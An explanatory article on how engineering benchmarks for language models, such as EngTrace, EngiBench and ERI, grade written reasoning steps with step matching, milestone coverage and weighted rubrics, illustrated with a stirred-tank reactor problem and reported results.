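# Scoring the written reasoning of language models on engineering problems, and measuring its consistency over repeated trials

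## What is being scored and how a benchmark run works

An engineering benchmark for language models is a set of engineering problems and a procedure for scoring a model's written responses. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare models and find which kinds of engineering work a model does badly. Most widely used benchmarks score only the final answer, as the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. A growing number also score the steps that lead to the answer, and some run each problem several times because a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next.

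The problems vary a good deal. In a textbook calculation, the model receives all the data in words and must return a number or a formula. Diagram problems, the subject of *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), put part of the data in a drawing. Open-ended planning tasks, which make up one level of *EngiBench* (2025), have no single right answer. In design tasks, such as those in EngDesign, a simulation program tests whether the model's design meets the specification. The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) covers nine engineering fields and seven question types with more than 57,000 items.

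### One measurement from start to finish

Take a textbook calculation. A continuous stirred-tank reactor is a vessel with a steady flow of liquid in and out and a stirrer that keeps the contents uniform. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *ENGTRACE*, use the sizing of such a tank to illustrate their benchmark, EngTrace (EngChain in its first version). Suppose that a substance A enters the tank at 2.50 moles per second and leaves at 0.50, and that the reaction consumes 0.0200 moles of A per second in each litre. How large must the tank be? In steady operation A does not build up, so the amount entering minus the amount leaving equals the amount that the reaction consumes, which is the rate times the volume. Hence

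$$V = \frac{F_{A0} - F_A}{-r_A} = \frac{2.50 - 0.50}{0.0200} = 100\ \text{L}$$

Here $F_{A0}$ and $F_A$ are the flows of A in and out, and $r_A$ is the rate at which A forms. This rate is negative when the reaction uses A up, hence the minus sign. The stirrer makes the contents identical to the liquid flowing out, so the rate in the formula is the rate at outlet conditions. In the benchmark, a worked solution like this one is taken as correct and called the reference solution.

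The evaluator sends the model a prompt (the text it replies to) containing the problem. For step grading, the prompt has to get the model to write out its steps so that a grader can see them. Gull and colleagues instruct the model to work as an expert engineer and to use set headings for the known values with their units, the quantity to find, the governing equations before any numbers are substituted, a solution in numbered steps, and the final answer. A model's chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its final answer.

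Many recent models also produce a long working text before the reply, and some providers return it separately. Gull and colleagues grade only the reply. For one of their models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the providers reported a median of 3,060 tokens (fragments of words) per problem and a median of 2,380 tokens of separate reasoning, so graders probably never saw most of what the model generated. Even the complete text would not establish how the model arrived at its answer. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* warns that a written rationale may not faithfully represent the model's internal computation, so a step score should be read as a grade for the written work only.

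A trial is one independent run of a model on one problem under fixed settings. The settings include the prompt, any tools the model may use and the maximum length of its output, and they can greatly affect the results. Gull and colleagues ran eleven models once on each of 2,250 problems. Of the 24,750 replies, 263 had no readable final answer and scored 0. In 99 of these, GLM-5.3 reached the output limit and returned nothing. Those blank replies left it seventh of the eleven models, but it ranked first when only replies that stated an answer were counted.

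The reply then goes to a grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model. The grader often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria with points or levels. A criterion is one line of the rubric, and the grader judges it met or unmet, or assigns it a level. A rubric for the reactor might have four criteria, worth one point each:

1. The reply sets up the balance for a well-mixed tank.
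2. It takes the reaction rate at outlet conditions.
3. It finds that the reaction consumes 2.00 moles of A per second.
4. It reports a volume of 100 L.

Other rubrics use a single scale for the whole reply. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), models grade mathematics solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 means complete and accurate, 2 means minor errors and 1 covers serious logical errors. A model grader receives its rubric in a separate prompt. One grading prompt in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) contains the question, the reply, a reference answer that would score 5, and a description of each score from 1 to 5. The grader must compare the reply with those descriptions in writing before it gives a score, and it must not mark down a valid alternative just because its wording differs from the reference.

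At the end the evaluator averages. If $s_{it}$ is the score of trial $t$ on problem $i$, and the run has $N$ problems with $K$ trials on each, the benchmark score is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} s_{it}$$

The main EngTrace run has $K = 1$. This kind of average does not show how consistently a model solves each problem. Suppose two models each attempt two problems four times. Model A solves the first problem every time and never solves the second, while model B solves each problem twice. Both score 0.5, but an engineer could rely on model A for the first problem and could not rely on model B for either.

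### Why evaluators read the steps

A model could reach the correct answer, 100 L, by wrong reasoning. It might treat the reactor as a long pipe in which liquid moves along unmixed, assume that the reaction runs at 0.0200 over the whole length, and divide 2.00 by that rate. This matches the stirred-tank answer only because the model held the rate constant. Most reactions run faster where there is more A, so in a real pipe the rate is highest near the inlet, and a pipe needs less volume than a stirred tank for the same conversion. A model that treats a stirred tank as a pipe when the rate varies will therefore specify a tank that is too small.

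In another reply, the model writes the correct balance, takes the rate at the outlet and subtracts to get 2.00, but then misplaces a decimal point and calculates 2.00/0.0200 as 10 L instead of 100 L. A check of the final answer gives the pipe reply full marks and this one none. The four-criterion rubric gives the pipe reply two points, for the amount consumed and the final volume, and this one three, so the two methods rank the replies in opposite orders. The rubric's ranking is not obviously better, because a tank built to this reply's answer would be a tenth of the necessary size, even though the algebra is correct.

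According to research on competition mathematics that Gull and colleagues cite, as many as half of models' correct answers rest on erroneous steps, but right answers based on a wrong principle, as in the pipe reply, were very rare in their own engineering data. Fifteen domain experts labelled the steps of 300 replies from five models and found 178 incorrect steps behind correct final answers, of which 175 were calculation slips. The correctness of the final answer almost perfectly predicted whether the experts judged the reasoning sound (0.974 on a measure where 1 is perfect prediction and 0.5 is chance).

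Sound work with a wrong result is much easier to find. Domain experts read 137 wrong answers from four other models, and calculation errors were the most common fault for each model. Across the full run, the wrong answers from the four lowest-scoring models contained 46% to 59% of the intermediate quantities in the reference solutions, compared with at most 17.5% expected by coincidence.

For textbook calculations, then, reading the steps is more useful for crediting partial work and telling strong models apart than for exposing lucky answers. The best five of the eleven models scored between 0.969 and 0.988 on final answers, so those scores barely separate them. But between 0.6% and 14.3% of their correct answers, depending on the model, included a displayed calculation that did not follow from its own numbers. Part of that spread arises because some models write out more arithmetic than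 others, which gives them more chances to make a visible error.

The rare case still matters because it is hard to catch. Gull and colleagues took a correct reply about flow in a rectangular channel and altered one rule, without changing any numbers, so that it gave the hydraulic radius as perimeter over area instead of area over perimeter. The altered reply passed all their numerical checks, and two of the three model graders that saw the altered step labelled it a conceptual error. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* argues that the final answer may also be a poorer guide on longer and less familiar problems than it was here, and open-ended tasks have no single number to check.

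### Four things that vary

A second run of the same benchmark will usually give slightly different scores. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI from Stanford AIMS Lab, traces such differences to several sources. Four matter most for step grading: the choice of problems, the model's reply, the grader's verdict and the wording of the rubric.

A benchmark is a sample of the problems that could have been written for it, so a model's score depends partly on whether the sample happens to suit it. EngTrace generates its problems from templates, which are pieces of code that produce versions of one problem with different numbers. It has 30 templates for each branch of engineering. With 30 per branch, Gull and colleagues could not distinguish gaps between branches from sampling noise when the gaps fell below a threshold that ranged from 3 to 19 points.

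The model's reply changes from trial to trial because the model normally picks each fragment of text by a random draw from a set of probabilities. Two trials on the reactor problem can diverge early and end at 100 L and 10 L, and an evaluator who runs only one trial records only one of those answers. These random differences largely cancel out over many problems. When Gull and colleagues ran four models three more times on 300 problems, the standard deviation of each model's average score was at most 0.008. But on a test of ten problems with one trial each, a single reply that changes from right to wrong lowers the average by 0.1. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that a new prompt format can also shift rankings, even with the random draw switched off, so repeated trials need an identical prompt.

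Graders disagree as well. A lenient grader raises every model's scores, which has little effect on their ranking, but a grader that favors one model's writing style can change the order. *EngiBench* addresses some of this by averaging scores from two language models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which each rate an open-ended reply from 0 to 10. Annotators with engineering backgrounds then review and adjust the scores.

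An ambiguous rubric can change the score of an identical reply. Suppose the fourth reactor criterion read "calculates the volume from the balance" instead of "reports a volume of 100 L". One grader would give the point to the reply with the misplaced decimal, and another would withhold it. The numbering of a scale may also affect scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* audits whether the direction of the numbering biases model graders.

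It is important to identify the source of error because each source needs a different fix. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that adding more problems will not help if the graders disagree. Running more trials will not fix a badly worded criterion either.

### Consistency and correctness

Consistency is the degree to which repeated trials on the same problem give the same result, whether or not that result is right. Stanford AIMS Lab illustrates this with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings agree but are all wrong. On the reactor problem, a model that answers 10 L in all ten trials is perfectly consistent but never correct. A model that gives the correct answer, 100 L, in seven of ten trials is less consistent but far more useful. Taking the most common answer over ten trials would correct the second model's errors but not the first's.

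An evaluator who reports that repeated trials gave "the same result" has to specify whether that means the same answers, scores or steps. Ten trials might all end at 100 L, six by way of the correct balance and four by way of the pipe, so that the answers are consistent but the reasoning is not. Or three trials might end at 10 L, 50 L and 1,000 L, which are different answers with the same final-answer score of 0.

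Testing a model on different versions of a problem is similar to measuring its consistency, but not the same. EngTrace's main run used fifteen versions of each of 150 templates. Every model solved at least one version of at least 145 templates, but the share of templates on which a model solved all fifteen ranged from 31% to 90%. Some of the failures may be bad luck on a single trial. Others may come from the version itself, since in 92 of the templates the line of reasoning changed between versions along with the numbers. Only repeated trials on an identical problem can separate these two causes.

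## Matching a model's steps against a worked solution

The cheapest way to grade written steps is to have a program compare them with the reference solution. This costs almost nothing and applies the same test to every reply, but the program recognizes only the method used in the reference, and most engineering problems can be solved in more than one way.

Matching steps against a reference predates the engineering benchmarks. In 2023 Golovneva and colleagues published ROSCOE, a set of automatic measures that score a chain of reasoning partly by how close its steps are in meaning to the problem text or to a reference chain. In the same year, OpenAI researchers scored steps without a worked solution in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labelled about 800,000 steps of mathematics solutions as right, wrong or neutral, and the researchers used those labels to train a process reward model, which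 scores new steps. ProcessBench (2025) later tested process reward models and ordinary language models on finding the earliest wrong step in a mathematics solution or reporting that there was none.

### The matching procedure

Gull and colleagues applied step matching to engineering in November 2025 with EngChain, the first version of EngTrace. EngChain has 90 templates from chemical, electrical and mechanical engineering. Each template generates 15 problems with worked solutions, for 1,350 problems in all. The templates also keep the random numbers physically sensible. For example, they give an aluminum alloy its own stiffness and check that a computed stress does not exceed the material's yield strength.

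If a worked solution is wrong, the scoring will give correct replies lower scores. For EngChain, a language model reviewed every template and scored it from 1 to 5 on criteria such as physical plausibility and mathematical correctness. Five of the 90 templates scored below 4 on at least one criterion, and the researchers inspected and corrected them by hand. In the current version of the benchmark, fifteen domain experts certify the templates instead.

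To score a reply, the program splits it into steps and compares each one with every step of the reference. For $m$ reference steps and $n$ reply steps, it fills in two tables with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. The first table, $S$, holds text similarities. These come from a cross-encoder, a language model that reads two passages together and returns a number for how close they are in meaning. The second table, $N$, has a 1 wherever the numerical results of the two steps agree within 2%, and a 0 everywhere else. The program then multiplies the tables entry by entry,

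$$M_{ij} = S_{ij}\,N_{ij}$$

and counts reference step $i$ and reply step $j$ as a match if $M_{ij}$ is at least 0.7. Because of the multiplication, a pair has to pass both tests. A step with the right words and the wrong number gets 0, and a step that happens to contain the right number in an unrelated sentence stays below 0.7.

Recall is the share of reference steps that have a match in the reply. Precision is the share of the reply's steps that have a match in the reference. Step F1 combines the two:

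$$R = \frac{\text{matched reference steps}}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{matched reply steps}}{n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A reply that skips half the derivation loses recall, and one that pads the derivation with irrelevant steps loses precision.

### A correct reply that scores 0.29

Suppose the reference solution for the stirred tank has three steps. It subtracts the flows to find that the reaction consumes 2.00 moles of A per second, takes the reaction rate at the outlet as 0.0200 moles per liter per second, and divides the first number by the second to get a volume of 100 L.

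Another engineer might work with the conversion, which is the fraction of A that has reacted. A model that does this could write four steps:

1. The fraction of A that leaves unreacted is 0.50/2.50 = 0.20.
2. The conversion is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80.
3. Full conversion at the outlet rate would need 2.50/0.0200 = 125 L.
4. The tank therefore needs 0.80 × 125 = 100 L.

All four steps are correct. With some invented but plausible similarities, the two tables are

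$$S=\begin{pmatrix}0.62&0.71&0.48&0.40\\0.30&0.35&0.55&0.33\\0.45&0.50&0.66&0.90\end{pmatrix},\qquad N=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The second step of the reply resembles the first step of the reference closely enough (0.71), since both describe how much A has reacted. But one result is 0.80 and the other is 2.00, so the product is 0. Only the final steps match. Recall is 1/3, precision is 1/4, and

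$$F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\frac14\cdot\frac13}{\frac14+\frac13} = \frac{2}{7} \approx 0.29$$

The reply with the misplaced decimal point scores much higher. Its first two steps match the reference and its third, which gives 10 L, does not, so its F1 is 0.67. The reply that mistakes the tank for a pipe has the same numbers as the reference (2.00, 0.0200 and 100), and it scores 1 if the cross-encoder matches the steps despite their different wording. Step F1 could therefore rank the only sound reply last on this problem.

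### Were the models right for the wrong reasons?

In the first version of the *EngChain* benchmark, Gull and colleagues tested eleven models. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini tied for the best final-answer accuracy, at about 63.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best step F1, at only 19.3%. On their project page, they present this gap as confirmation that models are widely "right for the wrong reasons", with fluent text that hides flawed logic.

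The reactor example suggests a different explanation. The faultless conversion reply scored 0.29, which is higher than the average of every model they tested.

The researchers' audit supports this second explanation. They had GPT-4o categorize all 4,118 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's unmatched steps, and it judged 73.9% to be valid steps that differed from the reference. The rest included 634 conceptual errors, 153 calculation errors, 81 steps that used a wrong input number, and 204 steps that were irrelevant, nonsensical or badly formatted.

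The low scores therefore considerably understate how many steps are sound. If a model's precision is 20%, meaning that a fifth of its steps match the reference, and 73.9% of the others are valid alternatives, then about 79% of its steps are sound.

The comparison between branches also looks doubtful. Chemical engineering was the hardest of the three by step F1, but GPT-4o, the grader, judged about 80% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's unmatched steps there to be valid alternatives, against 70% in each of the other two branches. Gemini had the most unmatched steps in chemical engineering but the fewest judged faulty, with 333 against 362 in electrical and 377 in mechanical. Chemical problems may offer more routes to the answer.

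The audit is weak evidence on its own because it covers one model and nobody checked GPT-4o's verdicts by hand. GPT-4o was given only the problem, one reference step and one model step at a time, so it could easily approve a step that rested on an earlier mistake. In later experiments by the same group, three newer model graders each accepted between 90% and 97% of the incorrect steps they judged, excluding replies from Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o rejected about 26% of the steps in the audit, so it was probably less lenient than those graders, but the true share of valid alternatives could still be well below 73.9%.

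Even so, the faulty steps would not show that models are right for the wrong reasons, because the audit does not separate steps in replies with correct answers from steps in replies with wrong ones. Every model in the study got more than a third of the problems wrong, so many of the faulty steps may come from replies with wrong answers.

Gull and colleagues later collected expert labels, which are much better evidence and go against the claim. Nearly all the incorrect steps the experts found in replies with correct answers were calculation slips. Improvements in models since EngChain probably don't fully explain the difference, because some of the replies the experts labelled came from older models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 70B.

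A second conclusion from EngChain, that most reasoning failures were conceptual errors rather than slips, also failed to hold up. In the audit, 634 of the 1,072 faulty steps were labeled conceptual errors, but domain experts who read wrong answers for the current version mostly found calculation errors. The models and many of the problems were different, which may account for some of the change. A grader that compares one step with one reference step may also mark a valid but unfamiliar formula as wrong.

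The worry about lucky answers is still reasonable in other settings, such as training. Wang, Guo and colleagues are concerned that if a verifier checks only the final result, training rewards a model for correct answers that it derived incorrectly. Their paper, *PRIME*, uses problems from mathematics and engineering to test whether automatic verifiers detect when a derivation and its result do not agree.

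### A panel for the unmatched steps

Gull and colleagues renamed the benchmark EngTrace in January 2026 and added a second check for unmatched steps. In the version of this design they later tested, a program first matches steps by wording and numbers, as before. If the final answer is correct but fewer than 80% of the reference steps have a match, the unmatched steps go to a panel of three language models: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The panel also reviews a random fifth of the replies with wrong answers. The conversion reply would go to the panel because its recall is 1/3, and it could regain the marks it lost.

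One revision of EngTrace still had 90 templates but covered 27 models. According to PulseAugur's *New EngTrace benchmark tests LLMs on verifiable engineering reasoning*, an automated summary, it found a trade-off between getting the numbers right and following the expected reasoning, and a "complexity cliff", meaning that abstract mathematical training did not carry over well to advanced engineering problems. The trade-off is hard to interpret if "following the expected reasoning" partly means using the same method as the reference solution.

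The group compared this design with domain experts' labels on 300 replies. The design's verdicts on final answers matched the experts' in 74.7% of the cases that the experts did not mark as partly correct, while a new answer check matched in 98.6%. The group deliberately favored answers that are hard to check, such as vectors and formulas, when choosing the sample, so the old check would probably match the experts more often on ordinary problems. Still, part of the gap between EngChain's 63.1% and the 97% or more that the best models now score may come from the checking.

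The panel had a more basic problem: a step with a misstated rule can still match the reference and never reach the panel, because the error leaves the numbers and most of the wording intact. The researchers planted 60 misstated rules, like the inverted hydraulic radius, in correct replies, and step matching caught 9 of them. When a model grader reviewed every step that had passed an arithmetic check, it caught 19.

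### Matching quantities instead of steps

The current version of EngTrace replaces step F1 with milestones, which are intermediate and final values that the template computes and that appear in the worked solution but not in the question. The program looks for each milestone anywhere in the reply, in any order and regardless of wording. It accepts values within 0.5% and allows for common unit conversions, such as a factor of 1,000 or 60.

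If a value is missing, a model grader called MiMo-V2.5-Pro decides whether the reply reached it in another form, failed to reach it, or did not need it. The score, milestone coverage, is

$$m = \frac{\text{milestones found by the program} + \text{milestones ruled reached}}{\text{all milestones}}$$

The tighter tolerance matters because a reply full of numbers will match some milestones by accident. Gull and colleagues compared how well replies covered the milestones of the problem they answered with how well they covered those of other problems from the same template. The difference in coverage was 0.705 with a tolerance of 0.5%, but only 0.568 with the 2% that EngChain had used.

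On the reactor problem, this method scores the conversion reply fairly. The rate of 0.0200 does not count as a milestone because it appears in the question. The 2.00 moles per second does not count either, because the program ignores values of exactly 0, 1 or 2, which are very common. The only milestone left is 100 L, so the conversion reply has full coverage, but so does the reply that mistakes the tank for a pipe.

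Valid alternatives still lose marks when there are more milestones. One problem gives the velocity field of a fluid, $u=-xy$ and $v=x^2-2y^2$, and asks for its vorticity (a measure of local rotation) at the point (1.3, 1.1). The reference evaluates two derivatives there, gets 2.6 and −1.3, and subtracts to find 3.9. One model first simplified the expression to

$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}-\frac{\partial u}{\partial y} = 2x-(-x) = 3x$$

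and then calculated 3 × 1.3 = 3.9. This is arguably the neater solution, but it contains only one of the three milestones, so its coverage is 1/3.

Sometimes the worked solution includes unnecessary steps. One problem about the viscosity of a gas gives the collision integral in the question, but two of the seven milestones are a molecular energy parameter and a reduced temperature, which are used only to look up that integral. A solver who applies the formula in the question has no reason to mention either. Qwen3-235B-2507 mentioned neither, and it also made an error in the final division. Its answer scored 0, and its coverage was 3/7.

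Gull and colleagues decided not to give credit for milestones that a reply did not need. They had tested the grader on 88 milestones whose values they had multiplied by 1.37, so that no correct reply would contain them. The grader called none of them reached but excused 22 as not needed, so crediting excused milestones would make it easy to earn marks for missing work. Without this credit, however, valid alternative solutions lose marks. When domain experts reviewed a sample of the milestones that the grader had ruled missing, they judged in about a third of their readings that the reply's route did not need the value.

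The researchers also report a version of the score that removes the unneeded milestones from the denominator. Its effect on four of the eleven models is as follows.

| Model | Final-answer score | Coverage by program alone | Coverage as scored | Coverage without unneeded milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.988 | 0.861 | 0.899 | 0.982 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.922 | 0.984 |
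| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.969 | 0.847 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.808 | 0.790 | 0.812 | 0.872 |

Claude Sonnet 5 is clearly ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash when only the program looks for milestones, but the lead almost disappears when the unneeded milestones are removed. Claude Sonnet 5 follows the reference route more closely, which is not a reason to prefer its engineering. The gap between gpt-oss-20b and the others remains under every definition, so it probably does reflect worse reasoning.

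Coverage also added little to the comparison of models. Of the 55 pairs among the eleven models, 36 differed significantly in final-answer score and 15 in coverage, and all 15 were among the 36. Coverage is more useful for describing how far an incorrect solution got before it went wrong.

Some errors can be found without a worked solution. EngTrace uses the model's written numbers to redo each displayed calculation it can read, and flags the step if the printed result is not a correct rounding. It would flag a reply that gives $0.92979^{2/3}$ as 0.95300, because the value is 0.95263. In the expert study's replies with correct final answers, 82% of the steps it flagged were real errors, and it found 43% of the errors. The best of three process reward models, the approach that grew out of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, was much less precise on the same replies, where about three in four of its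 flags were false alarms.

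## Rubrics made of weighted criteria and rating scales

Step matching and milestones both compare a reply with one worked solution, so correct replies lose marks when they take another route. A rubric describes what any sound solution should contain, and the grader judges whether the reply contains it. A reply can meet the criterion "finds how much A reacts" by subtracting flows or by working with conversion. But the grader has to understand the reply, and the rubric's writer has to decide in advance what counts as sound work.

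A short rubric for the reactor problem that credits both routes might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Treats the tank as well mixed, with the outlet reaction rate applying to the whole volume | 5 |
| Finds how much A reacts, either as 2.00 moles per second or as a conversion of 0.80 | 2 |
| Reports a volume of 100 L, within 1% | 3 |

The reference solution earns 10 points, and so does the conversion reply, which scored 0.29 under step matching. The reply that mistakes the tank for a pipe earns 5, and the one that misplaces the decimal point earns 7.

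### Four design choices

This rubric is specific to one problem. A general rubric applies the same criteria to every problem, for example "states its assumptions" or "gives units throughout". General rubrics take much less work, since nobody has to write new criteria for each problem, but model graders seem to do better with specific ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) tested graders from the Qwen family on medical questions and found that they were better at picking good replies over bad ones with question-specific rubrics than with general rubrics or none. *Rubric Is All You Need* (2025) reports that specific rubrics also beat general ones for grading computer programs when the problems allowed many different algorithms, while both kinds did well on a simpler set.

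A criterion can be a yes/no question or a scale with several levels. *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation* (2025) has examples of both. One question gives a mark for each of four treatments the answer names. Another gives one mark for a minimal answer without specific evidence, two for correct choices with little grasp of the evidence, and three for an answer that separates well-supported choices from the rest but lacks outcome data. Yes/no criteria are easier to check, but they give no credit for a near miss. Under the reactor rubric, a volume of 98 L earns no more than one of 10 L.

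A rubric can produce one overall score or several separate ones. Graders in the *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* give each reply a single score from 1 to 5, while *EngiBench* scores four capabilities separately. Separate scores are more useful for diagnosis, because a total of 5 on the reactor problem could mean a correct method with both numbers wrong, or a wrong method with both numbers right. But anyone who wants to rank models has to use weights to combine the separate scores.

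### How weights decide a ranking

Suppose that criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and that a reply earns $p_k$ of its $m_k$ points. The weighted score over $K$ criteria is

$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{p_k}{m_k}, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

For a yes/no criterion, the fraction is either 0 or 1. The reactor rubric has weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

Suppose two models answer a large set of reactor problems. Model A nearly always sets the problem up correctly but often makes arithmetic errors. Model B calculates reliably but mistakes the tank for a pipe in 30% of its replies.

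| | Well-mixed tank | Amount reacted | Final volume | Score, equal weights | Score, weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 90% | 60% | 0.817 | 0.835 |
| Model B | 70% | 90% | 90% | 0.833 | 0.800 |

Model B scores higher with equal weights and model A scores higher with the others, even though the replies are the same. Model A scores higher whenever the first criterion weighs more than 1.2 times as much as the last. The ranking therefore depends on how much worse it is to choose the wrong kind of reactor than to miscalculate the volume, which is an engineering judgment that the data can't settle.

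Weighting all criteria equally is also a judgment about their importance, and often a poor one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two replies about the capital of France. The wrong reply outscores the right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing, and each counts as much as correctness.

Overlapping criteria also distort the score. The four-criterion reactor rubric described earlier gave one point for using the well-mixed tank balance and another for using the rate at outlet conditions, which are nearly the same idea, so the reply with the decimal slip beat the pipe reply by 3 points to 2. If the two criteria were merged and all weights were equal, the replies would tie.

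Yang and colleagues derive weights from comparisons between criteria. A language model looks at two criteria at a time and picks the more important one for the task. It does this in both orders, and a preference counts only if the two answers agree. The preferred criterion then gets an entry of $\alpha$, a fixed ratio greater than 1, in a table of comparisons, and the other gets $1/\alpha$. If the model ranked the reactor criteria as method, then volume, then amount reacted, a ratio of 2 would give

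$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2 & 2\\ \tfrac12 & 1 & \tfrac12\\ \tfrac12 & 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

with the criteria in the order of the rubric. The weights are the solution of $Aw = \lambda w$ for the largest possible $\lambda$, scaled to add up to 1. Here they are 0.49, 0.20 and 0.31, almost the same as in the rubric. If the comparisons contradict each other too much, the model repeats them with its earlier reasons in view.

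On six datasets of paired replies, weights from this method identified the better reply more often than equal weights did. However, someone still has to choose the ratio. With the same order of importance and a ratio below about 1.31, model B would be ahead again.

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) uses a rubric for Korean essays with 16 criteria, grouped into content, organization and expression. When the researchers gave the three groups equal weight, two of the four models, Solar and Llama 3.1, swapped places. The difference between the models and the students was larger, and all four models still outscored the students.

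### EngiBench's open-ended tasks

EngiBench uses problem-specific rubrics for its Level 3 tasks, which have no single right answer. There are 43 of these tasks, taken from mathematical modeling competitions held between 2010 and 2024. Levels 1 and 2 have standard answers that are either right or wrong. Level 1 problems, such as finding the energy that a 200 W drone uses in 30 minutes, need one formula, and Level 2 problems need several steps. A software library for data-driven engineering design, also named *EngiBench*, is a separate project.

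The Level 3 rubrics cover four capabilities. The benchmark's own illustration is the design of a drone system for urban deliveries:

- Information extraction means finding the data that matter in a wordy description, such as payload weight, wind speed and battery margin.
- Domain-specific reasoning means applying engineering knowledge, here about flight mechanics and how batteries discharge.
- Multi-objective decision-making means justifying trade-offs between goals such as range, cost and safety.
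- Uncertainty handling means allowing for what the designer cannot know, for instance by adding a 20% battery reserve for bad weather and aging cells.

To build these rubrics, the researchers started from nearly 1,000 competition tasks and kept only those whose organizers had published a scoring standard. A language model then sorted the contents of each standard into the four capabilities and, for each capability the task covered, drafted criteria worth a total of 10 points. Reviewers with doctoral-level expertise corrected the drafts.

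The model graders award points for each criterion and justify them in writing before human annotators adjust the score. In the published examples, a reply's overall score is the unweighted average of its four capability scores. In one task, eight people pull on ropes attached to a drum to bounce a ball on it, and the solver has to calculate the drum's tilt after 0.1 seconds from the forces and their timing. One reply earned 7.5 for information extraction, 6.5 for multi-objective decision-making, 2 for uncertainty handling and 5.5 for domain-specific reasoning, for an average of 5.375. It lost most of its domain marks because it modeled the drum in two dimensions instead of three.

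The capability scores overlap more than their names suggest. The highest-scoring example, at 9.475, is about planning the use of pens on a sheep farm where pregnancies and litter sizes are random. The grader cited the reply's probability distributions as evidence for full marks in both information extraction and uncertainty handling, and it credited the formula for expected losses under three of the four capabilities. One good paragraph of this kind can therefore raise several scores.

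Average accuracy across 16 models was 82.9% on Level 1 and 66.6% on Level 2. Changing the wording or numbers lowered these to 81.5% and 61.6%. Reducing the problems to pure mathematics raised them to 89.4% and 79.2%, which the researchers take as evidence that models struggle more with interpreting a problem than with calculating. That is plausible, but the mathematical versions also come with part of the solution already done. One reduces a question about a floating platform to 60/(2 × 0.01 × 1000), leaving only the arithmetic.

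On Level 3, the models averaged 5.37 out of 10 on the original tasks and 5.34 on reworded ones.

| Model | Level 3, original | Level 3, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 8.73 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.11 | 7.00 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.79 | 6.38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.66 | 6.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.29 | 6.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.20 | 6.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.15 | 5.99 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 5.97 | 5.74 |
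| GLM-4-32B | 5.62 | 5.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.23 | 5.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.94 | 4.72 |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| GLM-4-9B | 4.83 | 5.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.34 | 4.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 4.04 | 3.81 |
| Llama 4 | 3.77 | 3.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.20 | 3.48 |

Human graders alone gave scores close to these. Models generally did best at extracting information and worst at domain-specific reasoning and handling uncertainty. Llama 4 did well on the structured problems but came second to last here. On one task it scored 0 for multi-objective decision-making because it did not discuss trade-offs.

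The small differences in the table probably mean little, since rewording the tasks swapped second and third place. The gap between models and people is much larger, and the way the human solutions were selected is unlikely to explain it. Those for the original tasks were award-winning entries, chosen by competition judges under the standards from which the rubrics derive, but strong students' solutions to the reworded tasks scored just as well. A bigger limitation is that the models in *EngiBench* date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind current ones, although the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

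### Criteria for a type of task, or for any reasoning

The ERI benchmark, from March 2026, sets success criteria for each type of task rather than each problem. A calculation should show its key steps and give units. A troubleshooting reply should set out several possible causes and propose checks to tell them apart. A reply about codes and standards should acknowledge that requirements depend on the jurisdiction and edition. Expectations also rise with difficulty. A graduate-level calculation must justify its method and state its assumptions, while a professional-level one must deal with constraints such as safety factors.

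This looks like a sensible compromise between specific and general rubrics, but the published results do not test it. In the ERI study, three model graders compared each reply with a reference answer and rated it on one general scale, from 1 for incorrect or irrelevant to 5 for accurate and well explained. Seven models each answered more than 5,000 questions:

| Model | Mean score, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
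| GPT-5 | 4.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.31 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.96 |

Every model scored lowest on design questions. The models also did worse on graduate questions than on professional ones, although ERI presents the professional tier as more advanced. A single score doesn't show why. GPT-5 may lead partly because its style is similar to that of the reference answers, which were written by GPT-5 Mini, a smaller model in the same family.

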